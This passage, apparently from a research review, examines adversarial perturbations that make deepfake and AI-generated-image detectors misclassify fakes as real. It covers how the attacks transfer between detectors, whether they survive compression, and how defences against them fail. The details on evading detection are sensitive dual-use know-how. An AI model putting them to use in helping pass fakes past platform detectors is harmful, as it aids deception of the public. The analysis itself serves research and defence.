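Team WM's two detectors provide a rough test of the two explanations for EOT's benefit. Both use the same face finder, so they probably work on nearly the same crops. If differences in cropping were the main obstacle to transfer, plain perturbations should have transferred easily between them, yet only 12% and 22% of videos fooled the other detector. EOT raised these rates to 46% and 47.5%, and the increase must come mostly from steadier gradients or larger perturbations. However, the two networks may resize their crops differently. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* also notes that architecture, face extraction, preprocessing and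 augmentation all varied together in this study, so the study cannot isolate a cause.

### Larger perturbations and other complications

EOT improved transfer but also made the perturbations larger. Their mean size rose by about 75%, from 0.0077 to 0.0135. Perturbations computed on XceptionNet had the largest average gain, 30 points, but also tripled in size. When Hussain and colleagues matched the sizes of plain and EOT perturbations on compressed video, most of EOT's apparent advantage disappeared. Neekhara and colleagues did not run this comparison for transfer.

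One comparison in their results suggests that perturbation size is not the whole explanation. EOT perturbations from Seferbekov's detector, of size 0.010, fooled Team WM's detectors on 72.5% and 62.0% of videos. Plain perturbations from NTechLab's detector were larger, at 0.013, but fooled them on only 66.5% and 49.5%. This is only weak evidence, because the two source detectors have the same architecture but different weights.

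The description of the attack also leaves it unclear how strong the plain version was. Neekhara and colleagues run the attack until the probability of the desired label exceeds 0.99, but the margin loss they give reaches zero at 0.5. They may have used a different loss, or the plain perturbations may have stopped close to the decision boundary, where a small difference between detectors could undo them.

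The transfer rates may also count videos that a detector misclassified before any attack. Neekhara and colleagues say they excluded these videos, which should have left fewer than 200 per detector. But every rate in the table above is a multiple of half a percentage point, as expected if all 200 were counted. It would be surprising if all four detectors had classified every video correctly, since the paper lists an AUC of only about 0.72 for each on the DFDC test set. Counting the detectors' own errors as successful transfers would inflate the rates for both attacks, so the 22-point difference between them is more reliable than either average.

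The rates also combine attacks that make fake videos pass as real with attacks that make real videos pass as fake. Readers therefore can't tell from them how often a fake passed as real, which matters most for a platform trying to catch deepfakes.

### Universal perturbations

Neekhara and colleagues compute their universal perturbations, the single patterns for every frame of any video, by minimising

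Σₓ E[ loss(f(t(x + δ))) ] + c · ‖δ‖²

over frames x from the training videos and random transformations t. The last term, with c set to 0.01, discourages large patterns. (The printed formula has the length of δ without the square, but it serves the same purpose.) Because the pattern has to work on many faces at once, it cannot rely on the gradient at any particular frame, so this method averages over images as well as transformations.

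The patterns transferred to the other detectors on 67.9% of videos on average, compared with 60.7% for the EOT perturbations computed frame by frame. But the patterns had a budget of 40/255 (0.157), more than eleven times the mean size of the frame-by-frame perturbations. Even so, the pattern computed on XceptionNet fooled Team WM's other detector on only 20% of videos, compared with 46% for the frame-by-frame perturbations. For NTechLab's detector, Neekhara and colleagues also tried other budgets. They report high success on several targets with budgets below 0.1, where they consider the pattern fairly hard to see.

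### Input diversity and translation-invariant attacks

Researchers working on ordinary image classification developed related methods specifically to improve transfer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, compare an iterative attack to a network that overfits its training data. They use a common remedy for overfitting, varying the data at random. At each step, their attack has a 50% chance of enlarging the 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 329 pixels and padding it with zeros to 330. Otherwise it uses the image unchanged.

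They name three differences from EOT. They aim to fool unknown networks, whereas EOT was designed for a known one. They want to prevent overfitting, while EOT is meant to make perturbations withstand transformations. They use one random draw per step instead of an average over several. This last difference is smaller than it appears, because EOT with K = 1 also uses one draw per step, and some of the averaging then happens across successive steps.

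Xie and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 15/255. These are the average transfer rates between four normally trained networks, and from those four to three networks trained to resist attacks:

| Attack | Normally trained targets | Targets trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| With input diversity | 36.9% | 6.6% |
| With input diversity and momentum | 65.3% | 18.5% |

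Input diversity more than doubled transfer between ordinary networks, which all received the same 299-pixel images. This again suggests that random transformations help even when the target applies none. The much lower rates in the last column show that the target's training can strongly limit the effect.

The translation-invariant attack of Dong and colleagues approximates an average over small shifts by blurring a single gradient. Its objective, a weighted average over transformed images, is closer to EOT's, but it uses only shifts and requires no sampling. Dong and colleagues designed it to attack defended networks, which they found base their decisions on different regions of the image than ordinary networks do.

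The original papers used different source networks and baselines, which makes their gains hard to compare. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran many attacks under common conditions: 1,000 images, ResNet-50 as the source, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. They warn that many published attacks look better than they are because the comparisons leave out strong earlier methods. These averages come from their results for each target:

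| Attack | Seven ordinary targets | Five defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Input diversity, one draw per step | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Translation-invariant | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| Several resized copies averaged per step | 76.4% | 50.2% |

All four attacks use momentum. The last one, the Diversity Ensemble Method, is the closest to EOT. It beat input diversity by 25 points on ordinary targets, which suggests that averaging within each step helps, but it also computes more gradients per step and uses different resizing factors. The translation-invariant attack helped against defended targets and did slightly worse than momentum alone on ordinary ones, which fits its purpose.

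Combining several kinds of transformation usually helps further. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) found that attacks mostly transferred better as more kinds were used in parallel. But in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), two methods that rescale or mix images stopped helping once the attack also dropped random patches of the perturbation. The suggested reason is that the copies had become too unlike normal images.

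Attacks with the same budget can distort images by different amounts, because an attack with steadier gradients may push more pixels to the limit. Korgialas and colleagues tested these methods on deepfake detectors and also reported how similar each attacked image remained to the original. The next table gives their results for 693 high-quality fakes, with three convolutional detectors as sources and a vision transformer as the target.

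| Attack | Fooled at least one source | Fooled the target | Similarity to original (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 99.7% | 4.1% | 0.78 |
| Input diversity | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0.87 |
| Translation-invariant | 87.3% | 8.8% | 0.92 |

The translation-invariant attack fitted the source detectors least well but transferred best, and by this measure it also changed the images least. Input diversity did worse than momentum. The name of the input diversity attack does not make clear whether it included momentum. If it did not, this result agrees with Xie and colleagues, who got a higher transfer rate with momentum alone (41.4%) than with input diversity alone. All three attacks had very low transfer rates here, so neither method comes close to overcoming the difference between these architectures.

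### Whether surviving compression predicts transfer

If the same averaging helps perturbations both survive compression and transfer, those that survive compression might also transfer better. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They computed perturbations on DenseNet-121, kept those that fooled ResNet-34, and measured the destruction rate, which is the share that stopped working after rotation, noise, blur or JPEG compression. The rate was much lower for noise-averaged perturbations than for ordinary ones, even though the averaging did not include rotation, blur or JPEG compression.

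The noise-averaged perturbations transferred better and survived JPEG better under the same limit on perturbation size. This shows that one method can improve both properties, but not that either causes the other. The evidence comes from a single pair of networks, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether robustness to transformations in general improves transfer.

The link is harder to judge from other studies. *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) applied JPEG at qualities of 90, 60 and 30, as well as blur and noise, to images from several attacks. Its own attack left the detector with the lowest accuracy in most of these conditions. But an attack that fools more images before compression will usually fool more afterwards, even if compression undoes the same proportion of each attack's successes. The destruction rate avoids this problem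 because it counts only perturbations that worked before compression. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) found that JPEG had little effect on attacks designed for transfer, but it used a quality of 90, which is very mild compression.

A common cause could also produce the association. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) studied an attack that recolours images. As the colours became more realistic, the attack transferred less well and succeeded less often against defences, including JPEG compression at quality 75. The paper attributes the attack's resistance to JPEG to large, spatially smooth changes. Large changes probably help transfer too, so both rates could fall together even if robustness to compression has no effect on transfer.

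Some results count against the idea that attacks transfer better mainly because their perturbations survive compression. In Dong and colleagues' tests, blurring the gradient raised the momentum attack's transfer rate by only 9 points against a defence that compresses its input as JPEG, but by 16 to 21 points against each of the other seven defences. If surviving compression were the main reason, the gain should have been largest against the JPEG defence. This is weak evidence, however, because the networks behind the defences differed. Kim and colleagues' blurred perturbations are a clearer counterexample. Compression tends to preserve such patterns, but they failed completely against a detector that uses fine noise.

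For deepfake video, Hussain and colleagues measured only whether attacks survive compression, and Neekhara and colleagues measured only whether they transfer. A direct test would compare several types of perturbation of the same size, running every video through the source and target detectors before and after H.264 compression. It would also need unperturbed fakes as a control, and perturbations that cross the source's decision boundary by the same margin, since a wide margin could help an attack both survive compression and transfer.

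## Which detectors share weaknesses

The four detectors that Neekhara and colleagues attacked differed in too many ways to show what stops a perturbation from transferring. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 detectors whose main properties varied independently, attacked each one, and tested every perturbed image on all the others. Perturbations transferred more often between detectors that shared a network design, pretraining or training data, but the size of each effect depended on the attack.

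### Sixty detectors on a grid

Each detector combines one of six backbones, one of two kinds of pretraining and one of five training sets. The backbone extracts features from the image, and a final layer uses them to reach a verdict. Three of the backbones are convolutional networks (ResNet34, XceptionNet and EfficientNet-B4) and three are transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Each was pretrained either to classify ImageNet photographs or to recognise people by their faces. The deepfakes used for training came from DF40, which covers 40 manipulation techniques. Four of the training sets each contain one family of techniques: face swapping, reenactment, synthesis of entire faces, or editing of facial features. The fifth combines all four families.

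Mamede and colleagues then took 2,000 fake test images and perturbed each one against every detector with two attacks, using an L∞ budget of 8/255. This produced 240,000 images. Pairing each of the 60 source detectors with the other 59 as targets gives 3,540 source–target pairs per attack. The transfer rate for a pair is the share of fake images that the target labelled fake before the attack and real after it. Fakes that the target missed before the attack do not count.

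Nearly all the detectors took images of the same size, and the study doesn't describe a separate face finder for each, so differences in preprocessing are unlikely to explain the results. But many of the detectors were weak. Their AUC averaged 75.3% on a mixture of all four families and 62.6% on fakes made from a different set of real videos, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on one family scored 93.1% on that family. A typical target therefore had to classify many kinds of fake that it had never trained on. It may have classified some of them correctly by only a small margin, in which case a small change to the image would change the label.

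### The two attacks

Mamede and colleagues used three of AutoAttack's components. One follows the gradient of the usual training loss and adapts its step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and one changes random square patches without using gradients. They left out a fourth because it needs at least three classes.

The other attack combines EOT with a margin loss. It minimises

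E[ max( m(t(x + δ)) + κ, 0 ) ]

where m is the distance, in logits, by which the detector's score for "fake" exceeds its decision threshold. This is the loss that Hussain and colleagues used, except that κ is 1 instead of 0. The attack therefore keeps working on a transformed copy until its score is a full unit past the threshold on the "real" side. For a detector with a threshold of 50%, that means lowering the probability of "fake" to 27%.

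The attack ran for 100 steps with 10 random copies per step. The transformations were rotations of up to 3 degrees, shifts of up to 3% of the image's dimensions (about 7 pixels), rescaling by up to 3%, and noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 levels. They did not include compression or blur.

The mean transfer rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the EOT attack, a difference of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 15.2). Failed attacks on the source detectors cannot explain the low transfer, because both attacks fooled those detectors on more than 99.7% of images on average.

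### Matched comparisons

Comparing all pairs that share a backbone with all pairs that do not would be slightly unfair, because two different detectors with the same backbone must differ in pretraining or training data, while detectors with different backbones may share both. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs that matched in everything else. In one setting, for example, all sources were pretrained on ImageNet and trained on face swaps, and all targets were pretrained on faces and trained on reenactment. This setting has 36 pairs, six with the same backbone on both sides and 30 with different ones. The gain from sharing a backbone is the mean transfer rate of the six minus that of the 30. The final estimate is the average gain over the 90 settings where this comparison is possible. They estimated the effects of sharing the other properties the same way.

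The table gives these gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source and target share | AutoAttack | Margin attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Architecture family, but not backbone | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

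The last row compares pairs of the same type, either two convolutional networks or two transformers, with mixed pairs. All eight gains remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and removing any one backbone or training set from the analysis does not change the main pattern. But Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so the intervals do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

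Starting from the same weights does not fully explain the effect of pretraining, because 750 of the 870 settings behind that row involve two different backbones, which cannot share weights. A convolutional network and a transformer that were both pretrained on ImageNet evidently still share some sensitivities after training on deepfakes. However, detectors with the same pretraining also tended to share image normalisation and training settings, which may account for part of the gain.

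Attacks did not always transfer well between detectors that shared training data. Under the EOT attack, transfer rates between detectors trained on all four families and those trained on swapping, reenactment or synthesis were 24 to 34%. For detectors trained on face editing, the rates were only 13 to 14%, although the combined set includes the same edited faces. The editing detectors recognised edited faces almost perfectly, with an AUC of 98 to 100%, but did poorly on the full mixture. They may have relied on an easy cue that was less useful to the other detectors.

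No group of detectors was consistently a better source of transferable adversarial examples than another. Examples made against transformers fooled convolutional networks about as often as the reverse, and transfer between detectors with different kinds of pretraining was similarly even. Neekhara and colleagues had found large asymmetries between individual detectors, which averages over whole groups can hide.

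### Whether EOT explains the difference

Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses that detectors share. Detectors with the same backbone may respond similarly to small changes in an image even after different training, and AutoAttack may mainly exploit this similarity. Detectors trained on the same data may learn the same fragile cues even if their architectures differ, and the EOT attack may depend more on those cues. They acknowledge that they did not measure gradients or internal representations, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

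Part of the pattern also comes from measuring in percentage points, because the EOT attack transfers more often overall, which leaves more room for differences. The next table gives approximate transfer rates, calculated from the study's averages and the gains above.

| Property | AutoAttack, not shared | AutoAttack, shared | EOT attack, not shared | EOT attack, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 4% | 26% | 16% | 30% |
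| Pretraining | 2.5% | 12% | 9% | 30% |
| Training data | 6% | 9% | 10% | 29% |

Sharing a backbone multiplies AutoAttack's transfer rate by six or seven but only about doubles the EOT attack's. Sharing training data raises AutoAttack's rate by about half and triples the EOT attack's. Both contrasts hold whether the increases are measured in percentage points or as ratios. The claim that the EOT attack relies more on shared pretraining holds only in percentage points, because shared pretraining multiplies AutoAttack's rate by almost five and the EOT attack's by just over three.

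It is also uncertain whether EOT is responsible for any of this, because the two attacks differ in other ways that could affect transfer. They use different losses and search methods. The EOT attack aims for a margin of one logit unit, while AutoAttack sets no such target, and the study does not report how far past the threshold AutoAttack's images ended up. The EOT attack computes 1,000 gradients per image, and the study does not give a comparable figure for AutoAttack.

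The supplement includes the comparisons of direction and the checks that leave out one group of detectors, but it does not test the margin attack without the random transformations or with κ set to zero, so it cannot separate the effects of these two factors. Running the attack with and without transformations, at both values of κ and with the same number of gradients, would separate them. Wu and colleagues showed that averaging over noisy copies improves transfer when computation is held equal, so EOT probably contributes to the 12-point difference. No similar experiment supports the idea that averaging changes which detectors share weaknesses.

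The study also does not test whether the perturbations survive compression. A random half of the detectors' training images went through JPEG compression at qualities from 40 to 100, but the target detectors received the perturbed images uncompressed. A perturbation that transfers well in this study might therefore fail after re-encoding.

### The best of many attempts

An average over all sources describes an attacker who picks a source at random. Mamede and colleagues also calculated an oracle rate, which counts an image as fooling the target if at least one of its available perturbed versions does. They used two pools of sources. The wider pool contains every detector except the target. The strict pool excludes sources that have the target's backbone or whose training set contains all of the target's fakes.

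| Versions available | AutoAttack | EOT attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single source | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best of the strict pool | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best of all other detectors | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

The jump from 19.52% to 62.59% is possible because different sources fool the target on different images. Suppose 30 sources each fool a target on 3% of images. The oracle rate is 3% if they all succeed on the same images, but about 60% if their successes are independent, because the chance that all 30 fail on a given image is then 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Real sources fall between these two cases.

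The strict pool contains 30 sources for a target trained on one family and 40 for a target trained on all four. With two attacks per source, the attacker has 60 or 80 attempts per image. The oracle rate is calculated as if the attacker knows which attempt worked, but an outsider could learn this only by submitting the versions to the detector and seeing its answers. Mamede and colleagues therefore call the rates upper bounds for an attacker without such feedback. These bounds hold only for this pool, since other sources or stronger attacks could do better. The assumption is harder to meet for a video, because the oracle would select the best version of each frame separately, while the detector may give only one verdict on the whole clip.

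Even the strict pool includes detectors that are fairly similar to the target. Half of its sources share the target's pretraining, one of the two most important factors under the EOT attack. All 60 detectors also trained on the same real images, and a target trained on all four families can be paired with sources trained on any one of them. The 64.48% figure therefore does not measure how vulnerable a detector would be to sources that have nothing in common with it.

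Averages, by contrast, can understate a target's vulnerability because they depend on which sources the researchers included. If Mamede and colleagues had added 59 sources that never fool a particular target, its average transfer rate would have halved, but the target would have been no safer, because an attacker could still choose a source that resembles it.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of shared weaknesses among seven detectors of AI-generated images. It measures an attack's success as the percentage by which the attack lowers the target's AUC, and its main comparison uses a perturbation budget of 16/255. One target uses the convolutional network ResNet-50. Perturbations from five of the other detectors lowered its AUC by only 4 to 6%. Those from the sixth, a modified version of the same network trained on the same data, lowered it by 99.3%, so the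 average of 20% is not close to any of the six results.

Three of the seven detectors use CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. Perturbations made against any one of these three lowered the AUC of the other two by at least 77.6%, but lowered the AUC of two convolutional detectors by no more than 5.5%. Perturbations made against any of the seven left at least one other detector almost unaffected.

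Eddoubi and colleagues then computed one perturbation on six detectors at once and tested it on the seventh. This lowered the seventh detector's AUC by 55 to 98%, depending on which detector was left out. Unlike the oracle, this attack needs only one attempt and no feedback. But its budget is twice that of the 60-detector study, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not describe perturbations of this size as imperceptible. Perturbations computed on all seven detectors lowered the AUC of five others, which other teams had trained independently, by 20 to 81%.

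They also tested random noise within the same budgets, a control that the 60-detector study lacks, and found that it lowered the AUC by 10 to 16% on average. Some of the label changes counted in a low transfer rate may therefore come from disturbing the image at all, rather than from a weakness the detectors share.

### Shared and unshared networks in practice

Many recent detectors train only a small classifier on top of a frozen public pretrained network, so detectors that use the same network have identical backbones and pretraining. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) found that knowing the frozen network alone was enough to fool a CLIP-based detector on 100% of images, a Swin-based one on 99%, and one based on DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, on 56%. Against CLIP, the attack still succeeded on 85% of images when the attacker used different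 training data, and on 70% when the attacker also did not know how the defender had varied the training images. *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (2026) describes the widespread reliance on such networks as a systemic vulnerability.

Among frozen networks, Musso and colleagues measured about 56% transfer between CLIP and Swin, but only 8 to 10% from either to DINOv2.

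Detectors with the same design do not always share weaknesses. Seo and colleagues added a third source detector to the attack described earlier. It had the same ViT-B/16 design as one of the two hidden detectors but different weights, and it recognised only about 70% of the unperturbed fakes. The attack's success rate against that hidden detector fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. They conclude that two detectors need to behave alike, and that sharing a structure matters less.

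### Different detectors and different images

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) report much higher transfer rates in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. As a baseline for a study of adversarial training, they attacked five published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, with a budget of 9/255. PGD, the iterative gradient-sign attack, took four steps, and FGSM took one. FPBA, designed for detectors of generated images, applies five random changes to the image's frequency spectrum at each step, somewhat like EOT. The table gives the share of attacked images that the target misclassified.

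| Target | Attacked images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Different from source | FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Same as source | Celeb-DF | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Different from source | Celeb-DF | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

PGD's 89.8% transfer rate between different detectors is far above any average that Mamede and colleagues report. Shared training data can explain only part of this gap, since even detectors with the same training set had average transfer rates of at most 37% in the 60-detector study. The counting method may also contribute, because Serrano and colleagues do not say that they excluded images that the target misclassified before the attack.

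In the last two rows, the source and target detectors were both trained on FaceForensics++, although the rows can seem to show a source detector trained on different data. Only the attacked images came from Celeb-DF. The results therefore do not support the conclusion of Serrano and colleagues that an attacker can do without the defender's data distribution.

The success rates in the third row are also surprisingly low. As the study describes the test, the source and target are the same detector, so PGD should succeed almost every time, as it does on FaceForensics++. But it succeeded slightly less often than against different detectors. Mistakes the detectors made before the attack could explain this. They were much less accurate on Celeb-DF, with an average AUC of 79.8% compared with 95.4%, and an attack that flips a detector's original label would correct existing mistakes as well as cause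 new ones. The study doesn't give error rates for unperturbed images, so this explanation can't be checked from its results.

### A competition with unknown detectors

The ImageCLEF 2026 competition tested participants' fake images on detectors the participants had not seen. Kim and colleagues, whose attack also included random resizing, first tried their images on five groups of detectors outside the 12 they had optimised against. Between 89% and 100% of the images passed as real. In the official results, the team scored 90.2% against the organisers' detectors but only 57.6% against other participants' detectors.

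Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture, arguing that the organisers' detectors probably belonged to the same families as their own 12 sources, but they did not test this. In ImageCLEF's official results, all 11 entries in the image category did worse against the participants' detectors. Even the overall winner scored 75.4% against the organisers' detectors and 56.0% against the participants'. Some of the gap may therefore come from the detectors themselves rather than from their resemblance to one team's sources.

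The participants' detectors varied widely. One labelled only 10% of the organisers' real images correctly, so it would flag almost anything as fake. Another recognised nearly all real images but caught only 2% of the organisers' fakes. An average over such detectors is a poor guide to how an attack would do against a good one. The competition's results also don't include scores for the same images without perturbations. Kim and colleagues' pictures came from a recent image generator, and some would probably have passed as real unaltered. The 57.6% is therefore an evasion score for the finished fakes, and it is unknown how much of it is due to the perturbation.

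ACM Multimedia's *AADD-2026* competition came closer to testing compression and transfer together. Teams received two of eight detectors and perturbed 1,600 fake images. The organisers then applied random JPEG compression and social-media-style processing to the images before scoring them. The published scores combine success with similarity to the original image, so readers cannot tell from them how often the perturbations transferred.

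## Defences and their limits

The operator of a detector can alter each image before classifying it, look for signs that someone has perturbed it, or train the detector on perturbed images. All three have done well against perturbations computed without regard to the defence. They usually do much worse in tests where the attacker plans for the defence, and nobody has tested some recent defences this way.

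### Random changes to the input

EOT was designed for changes such as a moving camera, but it became a standard test of defences because some defenders began to change images at random to protect classifiers. One such defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 331, much as the input-diversity attack does. There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position, so a perturbation computed for the original alignment is usually misaligned when it reaches the classifier.

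The inventors of this defence also tried an attack optimised over a small, fixed set of combinations. The classifier still recognised 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly, and they called an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran such an attack, using EOT to draw new combinations at every step. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred in all ten of ten trials. The earlier attack had overfitted its fixed set. If one perturbation works for nearly all combinations, an attacker doesn't need to guess which combination the defender will draw.

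They also broke the transformations Guo and colleagues had proposed. EOT alone was enough against random cropping and rescaling. Breaking two defences that randomly rebuild parts of the image also required the straight-through gradients used against JPEG. Accuracy under the strongest of these defences fell from above 60% to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered. Another defence switches off neurons at random, and its inventors had tested it against an attack with a single gradient step. An iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at each step also reduced its accuracy to 0%.

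The original tests were misleading because a perturbation computed on an undefended classifier is tuned to pixel values that the defended classifier never receives. Almost any change to the image will spoil some of these perturbations, whether or not it makes the classifier harder to fool.

The same gap appears in video. In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared defences for networks that recognise actions in short clips. The table shows accuracy for one of their two networks on 101 clips, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The informed attack used straight-through gradients, averaged over 20 random samples per step. Diffusion purification adds noise to the video and then uses a generative model to remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation as well.

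| Defence | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | Informed attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 99% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| Shuffling the frames | 95% | 84.1% | 5.9% |
| Diffusion purification | 94% | 88.2% | 39.6% |
| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 97.0% |

Shuffling looked nearly as good as purification until the attacker took it into account. VideoPure, a refined form of purification, is at most 55.4% accurate against an informed attacker, because an attack that ignores the defence reduces it to that level and an informed attacker could use the same attack. In the same test, VideoPure was 97.0% accurate under the informed EOT attack, but this shows only that the attack failed to find a useful gradient. Under another informed attack its accuracy was 100%, higher than with no attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list this pattern, in which attackers with less information do better, as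 a warning sign. They also recommend counting an image as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Jiang and colleagues instead average the results of the six attacks, which gives 85.9%.

Some defenders count the extra computation that EOT requires as protection. *MOAT* (2026), a defence against inputs designed to slow down vision transformers, relies partly on this argument. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject it, since a model is no more robust if fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra computation could still matter to someone who wants to perturb thousands of videos, but then the defender should claim only that the attack takes more computation.

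EOT is also used to test defences against attackers who can only query a model. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence that randomly rescales the scores a model returns. In its tests on small photographs, an attacker who averaged several answers per query succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time against earlier randomised defences. Averaging removes only the random part of a defence, so it doesn't undo the one in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), which distorts the scores in a fixed way. Surviving EOT is therefore weak evidence that this kind of defence works, and testing it properly requires an attack designed around the distortion. Neither defence would stop a perturbation computed on another detector, because that attacker doesn't use the defended model's scores.

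### Compression before classification

Compressing every image before it reaches the model is an old defence, and early experiments with JPEG tested it mostly against attackers who did not expect it. Hurtik and Sochor (2026) tested it with many more codecs in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*. They study face recognition for identity documents, where a portrait may have to fit into 1,024 or even 512 bytes.

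Researchers perturbed face crops and used four recognition networks to measure the cosine similarity between each compressed crop and the original face. The attack's surviving effect is the similarity for the clean crop minus the similarity for the perturbed one. Before compression, this difference was 0.37 for an attack that replaces some of the face's fine detail with crafted noise, with a budget of 0.06 (about 15 levels). The table shows how much of the difference remained after compression. It also shows the equal error rate for unperturbed faces, which is the error rate at the threshold where the recogniser wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often.

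| Codec | Attack left, 512 bytes | Attack left, 1,024 bytes | Equal error rate, 512 bytes | Equal error rate, 1,024 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 2000 | 0.005 | 0.069 | 19.5% | 3.23% |
| JPEG | 0.056 | 0.261 | 33.4% | 0.25% |
| Their own neural codec | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.22% | 0.14% |

JPEG 2000 removed perturbations best in almost every case, while the neural codec preserved identity very well but also preserved most of the attack. The measure compares clean and perturbed faces after compression, so a codec that ruins both equally also scores well. JPEG at 512 bytes left little of the attack, but at that size the recogniser was wrong a third of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

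The attacks were also easy for a codec to weaken. Hurtik and Sochor gave the attacker no access to the recognisers and did not optimise any of the three attacks through compression, which they leave to future work. After JPEG 2000 compression to 1,024 bytes, a perturbation computed on CLIP kept about 9% of its original effect, the fine-detail attack kept 19%, and a perturbation computed on a small network trained on other people's faces kept 31%. They suggest that this last perturbation relies less on the highest frequencies, which also tends to be true of perturbations optimised for compression.

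Heavy compression also removes the traces that a deepfake detector needs. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, three published detectors lost 12.8, 13.2 and 21.9 points of AUC when FaceForensics++ videos went from light to heavy H.264 compression. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that at JPEG quality 30, a DINOv2-based detector's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 52.3%, which is close to guessing.

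*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved three detectors' performance on attacked images, because it disturbed the perturbations. As compression increased, the damage to the detectors' performance outweighed this benefit. An operator therefore cannot rely on increasing compression alone to remove the attack.

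### Looking for signs of a perturbation

A perturbation tuned to exact pixel values should lose some of its effect when those values change slightly, while an ordinary image's score should stay about the same. After the ImageCLEF competition, Kim and colleagues tried to use this difference to detect perturbed images, working with the ones they had entered.

Their first version ran three cropped copies of each image through eight detectors and recorded the 24 changes in score. A classifier trained on these changes separated perturbed from clean images with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC, also called AUC, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen perturbed image higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

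The test failed on the competition's own images because it flagged JPEG compression as an attack. Kim and colleagues estimated each image's JPEG quality from the strength of its block edges. The false alarm rate was 6.7% at an estimated quality of 90 or more, 23.0% between 70 and 80, and 87.2% below 50. When they compressed twenty real photographs at moderate quality, the scores changed in nearly the same pattern as under an attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96. The classifier had evidently learned to detect altered fine detail regardless of the cause.

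A second version measured how unusual an image's internal representation was. In a pilot with 100 images of each kind, it perfectly separated attacks from clean images and from JPEGs. On the full test set, it recognised none of the team's own 1,002 perturbed images, because its thresholds depended on the statistics of the small pilot sample.

The third version needs only one detector and no fitted thresholds to produce its score. The score is the change in the logit under a median filter, which takes the middle value of each 3×3 neighbourhood:

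s(x) = | f(T(x)) − f(x) |

where f is the logit for "fake" and T is the filter. In a pilot with one detector, the logit moved by about 31 on perturbed images and by 0.85 on real ones. Kim and colleagues nearly missed this, because they had first looked at probabilities, which hardly change once they are close to 0 or 1.

They compared six detectors built on the same CLIP network. Only one, called EFFORT, worked well on all four kinds of perturbed image:

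| Perturbed images | Uncompressed | After JPEG at quality 80 | Same, with four filters combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their competition entries | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Other generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Reenactments | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

At JPEG quality 70, the AUROC for face swaps was 0.47, and no combination of filters gave a usable signal at that quality or below. JPEG and the small median filter remove mostly the same fine detail, so after compression the filter has little left to change. A platform would need to catch only the compressed images that still fooled EFFORT, but the results don't show how many there were.

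The first row is also the most favourable case, because EFFORT was one of the 12 detectors those perturbations were computed on. Kim and colleagues expect results against other people's attacks to be closer to those in the remaining rows. The reason EFFORT did so much better than five detectors with the same backbone is unknown. Kim and colleagues had predicted that the signal would be strongest in detectors that changed CLIP least, but EFFORT changes it heavily.

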